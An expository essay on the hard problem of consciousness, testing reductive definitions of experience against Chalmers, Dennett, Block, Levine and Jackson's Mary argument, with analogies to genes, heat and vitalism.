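# The Hard Problem of Consciousness and Whether a Reductive Definition Can Dissolve It

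## What the hard problem asks and what a reductive definition does

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why subjective experience accompanies the physical processes in a brain. Neuroscientists can study how a brain tells one colour from another, or how it makes a person pull their hand back after an injury, but the hard problem is why seeing the colour or suffering the injury feels like anything to the person. The philosopher David Chalmers named the problem in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), though the problem itself is much older. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), his reply to 26 commentaries on that article, he said he had contributed little more than a catchy name for something everyone already knew.

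Some philosophers and scientists argue that the problem disappears once experience is clearly defined. They offer a reductive definition, which states what "experience" means, or should mean, in purely physical or functional terms. For example, they might define experience as a change of state in a system, or as a model that the brain builds of itself. On this view, explaining the change or the model explains experience, and no hard problem remains. Critics reply that these definitions either use the idea they are meant to define or raise the same question again in another form. Judging this dispute takes care because reductionists offer definitions for different purposes, and a definition that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

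### A ripe tomato

Someone looks at a ripe tomato among green leaves. Light from the tomato reaches the retina, where different types of cell respond in proportions that depend on the light's wavelengths. The visual system uses differences in their responses to distinguish the fruit from the leaves. The person recognises a tomato, judges it ripe, attends to it while reaching for it and, when a friend asks, says that it is red. A complete account of the functions would cover each of these steps, down to the neurons that carry them out. It would also cover how the brain combines colour with shape and position, how it gains enough access to its own states to report them, and what differs when the person is asleep.

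Chalmers called the problems in this group the easy problems because researchers know what an answer looks like, though he guessed that the details would take a century or two of difficult empirical work. Solving each one means explaining how a system performs a function, where "function" covers any causal role in producing behaviour. One explains a function by specifying the mechanism that performs it. For example, a description of the mechanism that turns information about inner states into speech would leave nothing further to explain about reportability.

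Suppose neuroscientists finish explaining the functions a person performs on seeing a tomato. The person also sees its red, which has a felt quality different from that of the green leaves or the taste of the first bite. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, called a creature conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, and philosophers still use the phrase. Chalmers calls this experience; other writers say "phenomenal consciousness", or "qualia" for the felt qualities themselves. The hard problem is the question of why experience accompanies those functions, and why this experience and not another. It seems the same processing might have occurred without any experience. In 1983, the philosopher Joseph Levine had already named the missing connection between processing and experience the explanatory gap.

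Chalmers accepts that experience arises from a physical basis and allows that experience may play an important role in cognition. He claims only that, for any function, nobody can say in advance that explaining it will also explain experience.

### Why experience is hard to define

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, conceded that he could not define experience "in any remotely noncircular way". He was not embarrassed by this, since philosophers have a poor record with reductive definitions of anything. He thought one can only point to experience, using rough synonyms, such as "what it is like" to be in a state, and examples, such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain.

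Pointing can go wrong, and most of Block's argument concerns one way it does. He separated phenomenal consciousness, or experience, from access-consciousness, the availability of content for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. His main case is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Several writers had inferred that consciousness must serve to make information usable in reasoning, since these patients are not conscious of the line and cannot reason from it. Block answered that the patients lack both experience and access, so the case does not by itself show that experience is what makes information usable. If experience is simply defined as access, that conclusion follows from the definition alone.

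Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, pointed to experience more systematically. He didn't break it into component ideas, as one can break "rectangle" into four sides and right angles, because any current breakdown would beg the question against researchers who reject it. He also avoided a functional definition because researchers disagree about what experience does, if it does anything. Synonyms help little, since a person who doubts one term will doubt the others. He therefore defined experience by example, as one might teach somebody the word "pink". His positive examples include sensations, deliberate mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the release of growth hormone, a person's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four before anyone asks, and a display that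 appears for a few milliseconds before a mask covers it, even if it later influences what the person does. Experience is the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack.

The method works only if there is one such feature and people pick out the same one. Schwitzgebel thinks they do, as long as they don't try to be clever. He adds that the concept must leave room to wonder, at least for a moment, how experience relates to any given function or physical process. For example, it is an open question whether a snail feels anything when its eyestalk is touched. Defining "experience" as sensitivity to stimuli would make the answer yes, and defining it as what a creature can introspect and report would make the answer no.

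In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish objected that Schwitzgebel's definition assumes too little to support realism, the view that felt qualities exist. As an illusionist, Frankish holds that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist and only seems to. Schwitzgebel was replying to him and hoped to define something whose existence an illusionist would have to dispute. But Frankish can accept all the examples and agree that they have something in common, adding only that what they share is a set of properties that dispose people to judge that they have felt qualities. The objection succeeds against Schwitzgebel's defence of realism, but the definition still identifies what the debate is about. Frankish accepts this use of the definition and welcomes it as a neutral target for both camps.

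In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) examined the usual ways of characterising experience one at a time and drew a stronger conclusion. Illusionists have reason to doubt that a headache has a feeling defined as different from every physical and functional property, but no reason to doubt that there is some way a headache feels in the ordinary sense. Niikawa found no single sense of "experience" on which illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether one can reasonably doubt that it exists, and concluded that their dispute is basically about words. That probably goes too far, because two people who agree that they are talking about headaches can still disagree about whether an account of our judgements about headaches would leave anything out, and no choice of words will settle that.

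### Analysis, redefinition, identity

A reductionist who says "experience is such-and-such a process" may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One kind of reductive definition analyses what the word already means. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, describes how the analytic behaviourists of the last century took talk of a mental state to be shorthand for behaviour and dispositions to behave. The standard counterexample is Hilary Putnam's race of super-Spartans, who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince, cry out or admit to it. Behaviourists would have to deny that they are in pain. Functionalists handle this case better because they define a mental state by its whole causal role, including its effects on other inner states, much as one defines a heart as whatever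 pumps the blood. If "pain" means a state with that role, a person who has explained the role and still asks about the pain has misunderstood the word.

Chalmers uses "type-A materialism" for the view that once the functions are explained, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Some type-A materialists deny that consciousness exists, but more often they say that it exists only in a sense such as reportability. Evidence for an analysis of the word has to come from how competent speakers use and understand it. This puts the reductionist at a disadvantage at first, because someone who complains that "you have explained how the brain discriminates red, but not why the person experiences it" does not seem to be misusing words.

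A redefinition, by contrast, cannot be refuted by showing that it departs from existing usage. When astronomers found Eris, an icy body comparable to Pluto, the everyday idea of a planet was no longer enough to decide what to count as one, so they adopted a stricter definition. A redefinition should be judged by whether the new concept does the job people wanted the old one to do. Chalmers complained that much writing on consciousness fails this test because it opens with the mystery of subjective feeling but ends with a theory of reportability or introspective access, leaving the reader with the sense of a "bait-and-switch".

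The third claim is an empirical identity, like the one chemists discovered between water and H2O, which no one could have found by reflecting on the word "water". Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, allows that his two concepts of consciousness may likewise refer to the same thing in the brain. Chalmers calls this position type-B materialism. It holds that experience is a distinct concept and the question about it is real, but that the concept refers to something physical. The reductive slogan "experience just is process P" is often a claim of this kind, in which case it is not a definition of the word "experience".

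Reductionists go wrong when they treat support for one of these claims as support for another. Suppose somebody redefines "experience" as a certain neural process and then derives, from neuroscience alone, that people have experiences. Chalmers calls this cheating, because it means "building in the identity to derive the identity". The derivation is valid, but it shows only that people have experiences in the redefined sense.

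### Three tests

Each reductive proposal therefore has to pass three tests. It passes the circularity test if its definition neither uses the idea of experience it is supposed to define nor assumes the point in dispute. It passes the relocation test if, once we accept the definition, we can no longer sensibly ask why the defining process is felt. It passes the scope test if the definition covers roughly the things it should, and for a stated reason.

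Block's synonyms are circular, as he admits. Circularity is acceptable when the aim is only to point at a thing, but it is a serious fault in a reduction, which has to replace the idea with something else. Relocation is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as asking the question "sensibly". Someone can always ask it. Even after a geneticist has shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, someone can ask why it is a gene, but that person has missed what "gene" means. Schwitzgebel's examples are a fair test of scope. A definition should count headaches and dreams as experiences, but not the release of growth hormone. The masked display rules out any definition on which all sensory information that influences behaviour counts as experience. Snails can be included or excluded, as long as a reason is given.

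The tests can be applied to a recent proposal by two computer engineers, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *Consciousness, natural and artificial*. They note that definitions of consciousness tend to be circular, relying on "sentience", "awareness", "qualia" and "experience". They put those terms aside and build a model instead. In their model, a creature that plans must imagine possible futures, using the same machinery that it uses to sense the present. That machinery also triggers automatic reactions such as fear, so the creature needs a switch that marks input as real or hypothetical. Without it, the creature would flee from an imagined predator. They propose that consciousness is this switch.

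This may well be sound as a hypothesis about planning, but it struggles as a reductive definition. Sritriratanarak and Garcia ask how an entity can have awareness of "the phenomenal experience", and concede that they are still using overloaded terms, which they promise to make clearer. The definition also leaves open why anything is felt. A flight simulator could carry a marker that separates real from simulated input, and one can sensibly ask why the brain's marker should feel like anything when the simulator's presumably does not. A creature that never imagines the future has no use for the switch, so it seems the definition would deny it any experience even when it is wounded. Sritriratanarak and Garcia might accept this, because they treat physiological sensations as something other than consciousness, but then their account leaves out headaches, which almost anybody would count as experiences.

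### Why is global availability felt?

The best-known illustration of relocation concerns a much more developed theory. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind contains many specialised processors, which work unconsciously and in parallel, and one global workspace through which they communicate. Chandaria and colleagues use the usual image of a theatre. The specialists for vision, memory, language and movement sit in the dark, contents compete for a small lit stage, and the winner is broadcast to the whole audience. When the tomato wins, the person can use the same information to name it, remember it and reach for it. According to the theory, the contents of the workspace are the contents of consciousness.

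Chalmers thought global workspace theory was promising as a theory of accessibility and report. He then granted, for the sake of argument, that the contents of experience are exactly the contents of the workspace, and asked why that information is experienced. The best answer the theory allows is that the information is experienced because it is globally accessible. But this raises the original question again, because we can still ask why global accessibility should give rise to experience. The theory could be entirely correct about which contents people experience and when, and still not help answer that question.

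Proponents reply, as Chandaria and colleagues report, that global availability is central to what people mean in practice by conscious experience. This analysis has some plausibility, since people in a laboratory learn about each other's experiences largely through report, and a person can only report what is available for report. But availability might be only the sign by which people recognise experience in others. If Block is right that access and experience are different concepts, the reply describes how people use evidence of experience but not what the word means.

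A proponent can also drop the claim about meaning and assert an identity instead. *3. Reducing the Phenomenal*, a post on the Brains blog, takes this approach. It holds that we can think about the same globally broadcast content in two ways, from the outside as broadcast content and from the inside simply as "this", and that the apparent gap lies between these ways of thinking. On this account, asking why broadcasting gives rise to experience falsely presupposes that experience is a second thing for broadcasting to produce. The proponent must then justify the identity with more than a correlation. This seems to me the stronger position, though it gives up any hope of dissolving the problem by definition.

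The workspace definition also has a problem of scope. Researchers disagree about whether people constantly feel the shoes on their feet or feel them only when attending to them. If experience is defined as whatever wins the competition for the workspace, unattended shoes are not felt, and the definition settles an open empirical question by wording alone. The definition also extends beyond animals. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take a set of functional conditions drawn from the theory, treat them as possibly necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and check the architecture of several AI systems against them. Some readers will see this reach as a merit and others as a reason to doubt the conditions, but the conditions at least make the reason for including a system explicit.

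### Who begs the question?

Reductionists answer the charge of circularity by arguing, in more than one way, that the hard problem is itself circular. Tom Clark, one of the 26 commentators, objected that asking how experience "arises from" brain processes already treats them as two things. Chalmers answered that one can instead ask why certain physical systems are conscious, which doesn't assume this. His answer seems right, because the reworded question requires only that the concepts of experience and brain process differ, and Clark accepts that they do.

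Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, points out that many of the supposed problems can only be stated with technical terms such as "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness", which are defined in terms of one another. By that standard, the hard problem fails the circularity test even before anyone proposes a reductive definition. Defining the terms through examples, such as a headache, avoids the circularity, but as Frankish noted, what the examples pick out may still be functional.

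The most serious version of the dispute is about whether anything besides functions needs explaining. Chalmers reports Daniel Dennett as holding that nothing does: "subtract the functions and nothing is left". Chalmers finds this circular, and also thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Removing the hue of a colour leaves no colour to see, yet colour also has brightness and saturation, so functions might not be everything even if nothing remained without them. But he admits some justice in the complaint that his own arguments are circular, since they all assume a concept of consciousness distinct from any function, which Dennett disputes. He replies that the burden of proof is on Dennett, because informal surveys suggest that most people think something more than functions needs explaining, and Dennett himself calls his view counterintuitive. Frankish agrees that the intuition is powerful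 but denies that this entitles anyone to treat it as data, since whether felt qualities are real or illusory is the question in dispute.

Surveys can show which view is the default, but not that it is true. Type-A materialists expect people to keep asking why a process is felt, so the fact that people do so does not refute type-A materialism. But it is fair to ask its defenders for an argument that the question is confused, and that argument should not rest on the definition itself. Chalmers looked for such arguments in the materialist commentaries. He found that only Dennett openly maintained that the functions are all that need explaining, and Dennett argued for this in about a paragraph.

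## Genes, heat and life: definitions that closed a question

Reductionists about experience often appeal to reductions that worked. Biologists once had no idea what genes were made of, and physicists long argued about what heat was, but nobody now thinks that molecular biology leaves out genes. If a good definition helped to close those questions, a good definition of experience might close the hard problem too.

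### The gene

Biologists knew what a gene was supposed to do before anyone knew what it was made of. Offspring resemble their parents in particular traits, so something must store the information behind those traits and pass it on. This describes what a gene does without mentioning any chemical.

They then had to find out what does the job. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, a molecule with two strands that carry four kinds of chemical base. Each kind of base pairs with only one other kind, so when the strands separate, each one fixes the order of the bases on a new partner. In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland (1996) recalls that many scientists had thought it foolhardy to tackle the copying of traits directly, because they believed someone would first have to explain how proteins fold. Base-pairing gave the basic answer to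 the copying problem, even though protein folding was still unexplained when she wrote.

If a gene is whatever stores and transmits hereditary information, and DNA is what does this, it follows that genes consist of DNA. Chalmers jokes that no geneticist needs a "Genetic Identity Hypothesis", an extra premise that a gene happens to be present wherever some unit encodes and transmits hereditary characteristics. Encoding and transmitting them is roughly all it means to be a gene.

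This definition passes the circularity test because one can explain what it is to store and transmit hereditary information without using the word "gene". It also passes the relocation test, since it leaves no sensible question about why DNA is a gene. It handles scope well too, because it covers influenza viruses, which keep their hereditary information in a related molecule, RNA. Their RNA counts as genes because it plays the same role, whereas defining "gene" as a stretch of DNA would have excluded it. The definition that closed the question stated the role of genes, and the link to DNA was a discovery. The slogan "experience just is process P" resembles the discovery about DNA, and it needs some counterpart to the definition by role.

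Block's *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* describes how the same pattern would apply to the mind. Analysis of a concept shows that mental state M is the state with causal role R, and evidence shows that brain state B has role R, so M is B. Block warns that this picture is highly idealised, because the older theory of the role often conflicts with the theory of what fills it. Mendel, for example, thought that plants inherit different traits independently, but genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so DNA doesn't do quite what his theory required. Biologists adjusted the role as they learned about the mechanism, and reductionists can reasonably ask to adjust the details of "experience" in the same way.

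### Heat and water

Heat makes metals expand, starts fires and passes from a hot pan to cold water. Physicists found that the motion of atoms and molecules does all of this. Faster atoms take up more room, so the metal expands. Collisions pass the motion from the pan to the water, so the water warms up. Similarly, people knew water as the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and seas and that freezes and boils. Chemists found that it consists of H2O molecules, whose behaviour explains why it freezes and boils.

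Heat differs from the gene in that hot things also feel hot. Chalmers notes that this feeling is the only item on the usual list of heat's effects that isn't clearly a function. Molecular motion explains how a hot pan burns the skin and triggers its nerves, but not why this feels like anything, a contrast that Levine developed for heat and pain in *Materialism and Qualia*. Physicists could leave the feeling for others to explain and still rightly claim to have explained heat.

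### A hard problem of life

Vitalists believed that living things depend on some principle that ordinary physics and chemistry can't supply. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett imagined a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are only the easy problems of life. The hard problem, the vitalist says, is life itself, since one can imagine something that does all of these things but isn't alive. Dennett thinks one can only reply that this "exercise in imagination has misfired". Chalmers agrees that such a vitalist would be making a conceptual mistake. Dennett therefore wants him to show that people who raise the hard problem of consciousness aren't making the same mistake, and complains that Chalmers only restates his claim.

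Dennett's other example is a mistake that scientists really made. Brain researchers were once tempted to think that the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the middle of the brain, like a television, and that the work of understanding it began there. On this view, they could have explained everything up to the screen and still faced a hard problem of perception. That problem went away when researchers realised that the analysis begins on the retina, so no later stage has to do all the understanding. Dennett expects the problem of felt qualities to go away too if researchers break those qualities into functional parts from the outset. Dennett (2018) still held this view in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, calling the hard problem a "chimera" and urging researchers to ask instead what happens after some content reaches consciousness.

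Patricia Churchland's high-school biology teacher was a vitalist who could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and concluded that biology and chemistry would never explain it. She argues that a person's inability to imagine something is a fact about that person, not about life or consciousness. People are also poor judges of which problems are hard. Astronomers thought a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit was nearly trivial, but explaining it took Einstein's physics. They thought it would be very hard to learn what stars are made of, since nobody could collect a sample, but then found that each element leaves a recognisable pattern in a star's light.

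Chalmers denies that he argues from ignorance. He compares experience with sensorimotor integration, the brain's use of information from different senses to control movement. Researchers don't yet know how the brain does this, but they know that finding the mechanism would answer the whole question. They have no such guarantee with experience, because that question isn't about how the brain performs a function. This answers Churchland's charge, since "nobody knows" is no longer a premise, but it doesn't answer Dennett's, because Dennett thinks the question is about functions.

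Massimo Pigliucci, in *What Hard Problem?* (2013), took a similar line without treating consciousness as an illusion. He compared it with the circulation of the blood. Evolutionary biologists can explain why hearts exist, and anatomists and molecular biologists can explain how they work. He thought that once specialists had explained consciousness in the same way, there would be nothing left to ask. For him, wanting the explanation to include the experience itself is like asking what colour triangles are. He is right that an explanation of pain need not hurt, but Chalmers asks instead why the process hurts the person who undergoes it. The heart raises no parallel question, because an account of how it pumps blood round the body leaves nothing about circulation unexplained.

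### What vitalists wanted to explain

Chalmers also disputes the history, calling it "something of a convenient myth" that people once argued about life as he argues about consciousness. He says vitalists asked how a mere physical system could perform such complex functions, but never why life accompanies those functions. He thinks it is no accident that Dennett's vitalist is imaginary.

Chalmers quotes no vitalists, but the best-known one fits his description. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo and saw each grow into a small but complete larva. Cutting a machine in half does not produce two working machines, so Driesch came to think that no machine could be responsible, and he credited a non-physical agent he called entelechy. He wanted to know how half an embryo makes a whole animal, which is a question about a function. Papineau,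 in *The Problem of Consciousness*, lists vital forces among the influences that scientists once thought could move matter, along with magnetic, chemical and conscious mental forces.

Even Dennett accepts this, writing that nobody would have taken vitalism seriously if vitalists had not had separate phenomena to account for, such as metabolism and self-repair, and that the view collapsed once biologists explained these in other ways. Churchland's teacher is harder to classify, because someone who wonders how life could come from dead molecules might be asking about the functions or about something more. Still, if Chalmers is right about most vitalists, biologists never dissolved a hard problem of life, because nobody had raised one.

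This weakens Dennett's argument less than it might seem to. He argues that someone can ask "why does X accompany these functions?", find the question sensible, and still be confused. An imaginary vitalist illustrates that as well as a real one. But the example can't show that people who ask about experience are confused, so Dennett relies on introspection for that. When he examines his own consciousness he finds delight and dismay, sinking feelings of foreboding, an inability to hold more than a few items in mind, and tears at the memory of a death. He takes all of these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them. Chalmers replies that the experience of emotion and the visual field itself are far more obvious than most of what Dennett lists, and that Dennett gives no reason to think an explanation of the functions would cover them. Facts about living things can't settle this disagreement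 about what we find when we introspect.

### Light and the dark universe

Light raises a different difficulty for the argument from history. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a nineteenth-century thinker who claims that a hard problem of "luminescence" remains after the discovery that light is an electromagnetic wave. As Chalmers describes the case, this thinker objects that the theory leaves out the visibility of light. The thinker argues that a blind woman who knew all the physics would still be missing something, and that one can conceive of a universe physically just like ours in which everything is dark. These arguments closely match well-known ones about consciousness, yet light turned out to be an electromagnetic wave.

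Chalmers answers that all of them are really about seeing. The blind woman lacks the experience of sight, and a dark universe with exactly the same waves only makes sense as one where nobody has that experience. If Paul Churchland means that luminescence is something beyond the waves and the seeing, there was never any reason to believe in it.

The same answer probably applies to a remark by Francis Crick, reported by Patricia Churchland. Someone might claim to imagine a world where gases stay cold although their molecules move very fast, but no physicist would count this against identifying temperature with average molecular energy. If this person is imagining something coherent, it is most likely fast molecules that don't feel hot to anyone.

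On this account, the reductions of heat and light succeeded partly because physicists set the sensations aside, and a theory of consciousness can't do that because sensations are its subject. Chalmers argues more generally that people observe only structure and function in external objects, so they never have grounds for suspecting that some further property needs explaining. In his view, consciousness is the only case in which they have access to anything more, which would explain why the hard problem has no close precedent in the history of science. The argument depends on introspection providing that access, which type-A materialists deny.

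### Can anyone deduce water from physics?

Both sides so far have assumed that successful reductions work as the gene's did, where the concept specifies a role and the rest follows by reasoning. Block and Stalnaker (1999) challenged this assumption in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, arguing that nobody could deduce truths about water or life from the truths of microphysics by using concepts alone. If so, experience is not unusual in lacking such a deduction.

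Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that the deduction is possible in principle, given a full enough starting point. They write P for the truths of a completed physics, including its laws. They add T, a statement meaning "that's all", which rules out extras such as angels. They add I, a "you are here" marker, because even a perfect map of the universe doesn't tell a reader which planet she is on. Finally they add Q, all the truths about what it is like to be each conscious subject at each moment. If M is any ordinary truth about the natural world, such as "water covers much of this planet", they claim that

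(P & Q & T & I) → M

is knowable *a priori*, which means that reflection is enough to justify it, without further evidence.

Using P, an ideal reasoner works out the shape, movement and composition of every large object, which involves only a change of scale. With Q, she also learns how each thing looks and feels to people. She then has complete information about the clear liquid in the lakes, and if she has the concept of water, she can tell that the liquid is water. Chalmers and Jackson imagine giving someone a machine that stores P, reproduces the experiences in Q and lets her inspect any region of the world. She could use it to find out, with no other evidence, whether there is water in the Pacific.

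She would not need a definition of "water" to do this. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate the point with knowledge, which philosophers had by then tried and failed to define for four decades. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but readers can tell from the story and their grasp of the concept that it isn't knowledge.

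Some of Block and Stalnaker's counterexamples depend on leaving out I or T. In one, a woman has a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water. She can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on Twin Earth, where "water" refers to a different substance, XYZ. Chalmers and Jackson answer that her location is part of I. In another, molecular motion does everything that heat does, but so does a non-physical "ghost heat", so heat is not simply molecular motion. T rules out ghost heat. Block and Stalnaker object that T is not part of physics, which Chalmers and Jackson accept, since they never claimed that it was.

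Another objection, from Block and Stalnaker, is that armchair reflection on a concept is partly empirical. They argue that when people decide how they would use "water" in an imagined case, they rely on theories and preferences absorbed from scientific culture, such as a preference for simplicity. They mention jade, where people discovered two different substances under one name and decided that there are two sorts of jade. Chalmers and Jackson reply that someone who considers a detailed description of a world that isn't simple can still judge what would count as water there. Her belief that the world is simple would be false in that case, so it can't be what justifies her judgement. It may only have helped cause her to acquire her concept of water.

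This is a good answer about justification, but it doesn't guarantee that every case has a verdict. Chalmers and Jackson concede that many concepts are somewhat indeterminate and that people sometimes settle a hard case by stipulation. They also accept that scientists don't normally discover identities by deduction, and that no human could grasp all of P. Their argument rests on the claim that nobody who knew everything about a liquid's composition, behaviour, distribution and appearance could still wonder whether it was water. That is very plausible, at least for water.

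Including Q does no harm, even though experience is the thing in dispute. If the physical truths already imply Q, adding it changes nothing. If they don't, the rest still follows once Q is added, so the only gap is at experience. But the need for Q makes water and heat less tidy precedents than they first appear. Chalmers and Jackson think we have to know how something appears to people to know whether it is hot, and probably even whether it is water. The concept of a gene involves no such appearances, so it is the cleanest example of a reduction but also the least like experience.

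### If the deduction is necessary, and if it isn't

If Chalmers and Jackson are right, a reductive explanation of experience requires that someone who knew P, T and I could deduce Q. They take no position in the article on whether anyone could do so. The deduction would be possible if the concept of experience were functional, as type-A materialists hold. Chalmers and Jackson add that a future change in how people use the word "consciousness" would make no difference, because the question concerns the concept people have now.

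If Block and Stalnaker are right, the missing deduction from physical truths to truths about experience proves very little, because truths about water can't be deduced that way either, and water is certainly physical. Type-B materialists can then identify experience with a brain process on the same kind of evidence that supports other scientific identities. Chalmers and Jackson object that an identity nobody could derive would work like an extra law of nature, while Block and Stalnaker hold that identities don't have explanations.

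## Arguments that the explanatory gap is real

On Block and Stalnaker's view, identities never have explanations, so nobody has to explain why a particular brain process is pain. Other philosophers argue that a complete account of the brain would still leave something out, but they disagree about what follows. Levine concluded only that there is a gap in our understanding, because a full physical account wouldn't make clear why a process feels the way it does. Frank Jackson and Chalmers have argued that experience is something more than the physical, so the gap is in the world itself. Many materialists accept a gap in our understanding, but they have to reject Jackson and Chalmers's conclusion.

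### Pain and C-fibres

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine reworked an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke about pain and C-fibres, the nerve fibres that carry pain signals. Philosophers use "C-fibre firing" as a stand-in for whatever physical process turns out to go with pain. Kripke held that if heat and molecular motion are the same thing, neither could exist without the other. People seem able to imagine heat without molecular motion, but Kripke thought they are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes the mercury in a thermometer rise. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Someone who imagines pain without C-fibre firing therefore seems to be imagining a real possibility, so Kripke concluded that pain isn't C-fibre firing.

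Levine thought this went too far, because people can fail to notice that something they imagine is impossible. He used the contrast between heat and pain to argue for something more modest:

1. Before anyone knew what heat was, people's idea of it came down to what heat does.
2. Physics and chemistry explain how molecular motion does all of this, so "heat is molecular motion" leaves nothing unexplained.
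3. People's idea of pain includes what pain does, such as warning of injury, but also how it feels.
4. "Pain is C-fibre firing" explains how the body does what pain does, but nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit the feeling of pain better than some other feeling.
5. So "pain is C-fibre firing" leaves a gap that "heat is molecular motion" does not.

The gap is in our understanding, and Levine says his argument does not show that materialism is false. He also argues that a functional account of pain would leave the same gap. Block had imagined the nation of China carrying out the functions of a person in pain. It seems possible that the nation would feel nothing, so we would still want to know why a state with those functions hurts when a person is in it.

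According to Levine, the gap also prevents us from finding out which identity is true. Suppose we meet aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, in which valves open where our C-fibres would fire, and they wince and cry out as we do. Pain might be C-fibre firing alone, or it might be either C-fibre firing or the opening of those valves. Everything we know about human pain fits both hypotheses. If we could explain why C-fibre firing hurts, we would know which properties matter and could look for them in the aliens. Adopting a reductive definition of pain would give an answer straight away, but we would be choosing between the hypotheses without evidence.

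One objection to the gap is that "pain is C-fibre firing" may be a basic fact that has no explanation. Levine considers this and compares it to the value of the gravitational constant, which physicists take as given without thinking that their theory of falling bodies leaves something out. He answers that experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems such as brains, where a basic, unexplained fact would be odd. Block's reply is harder to answer. He thinks that scientists accept an identity for what it helps to explain, as "water is H2O" helps to explain why water freezes when it does. But this doesn't explain why it seems pressing to ask why the identity holds for pain and idle to ask the same about heat, whereas Levine's gap does. Levine admits that he has no general theory of when a demand for explanation is reasonable, so he can't prove that this one is. He has since come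 to doubt that materialism can meet it, and Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap* describes him as moving towards the view that subjective experience is basic.

### What Mary learns

In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see the structure of atoms. The archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose, but not what it would smell like. Frank Jackson published the best-known argument of this kind in 1982. In it, a brilliant scientist called Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows the outside world only through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including what every neuron does, what causes each state, and how people behave as a result. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time.

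1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. When she leaves, she learns a fact about human colour vision that she didn't know, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes Jackson's conclusion, which is about the world, from the weaker conclusion that Mary lacked some knowledge. It also explains how a person can gain knowledge without learning a new fact. Suppose John, who is in Amsterdam, has forgotten who he is and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he finds out that he himself is in Amsterdam, he learns something, but many philosophers would say he has only come to know an old fact in a new way. Most materialists say the same of Mary. Their reply depends on people having special concepts for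 their own experiences, and it accompanies the proposal to identify experience with a brain process.

Dennett denies that Mary learns anything when she first sees colour. He imagines someone trying to trick her with a blue banana, and thinks she knows so much about colour vision that she would see at once that its colour was wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that recognising the colour might give her new beliefs about what blue looks like, in which case she did not know everything before.

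The best-known reply that accepts that Mary gains something is the ability hypothesis of David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow. They hold that knowing what it is like to see red is a kind of know-how, the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles gains an ability on learning to ride, but learns no new fact. Lewis argued that the only alternative was that Mary's new experience rules out possibilities her physical knowledge had left open, which is incompatible with materialism. He thought materialists should prefer the ability hypothesis because it explains just as much.

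Critics of the ability hypothesis have tried to separate the abilities from the knowledge. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who is very good at picturing shades that lie between two she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see it. According to *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, the hypothesis gets the order wrong, because Mary gains the abilities as a result of knowing what red is like. That leaves open whether her knowledge is knowledge of a fact.

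Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna is a further difficulty for the ability hypothesis. Like Mary, Marianna grows up without colour, but she first moves to rooms full of coloured objects, such as abstract paintings and chairs, where she has no way to find out which colour is which. She can now recognise, remember and imagine blue, but she doesn't know that this is how a clear sky looks to other people, and she might guess that it looks red to them. She finds out when she sees the sky. She already had the abilities, so what she learns then isn't an ability. Materialists can still answer that she has come to know an old fact in a new way, so the example is better evidence against the ability hypothesis than against materialism.

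### Why Jackson changed his mind

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson had become a materialist by the late 1990s. He thought the scientific case for materialism was strong enough to show that his argument went wrong somewhere, though he still had to work out where. In *Mind and Illusion*, he rejects the popular reply that physical facts guarantee experience even though nobody could deduce experience from them. If nobody could deduce from the motion of a gas's molecules that the gas was hot, physicists would have no reason to say that its temperature is molecular motion rather than that it has molecular motion and no temperature. He therefore thinks a materialist has to show how someone might deduce what it is like to see red from physical facts.

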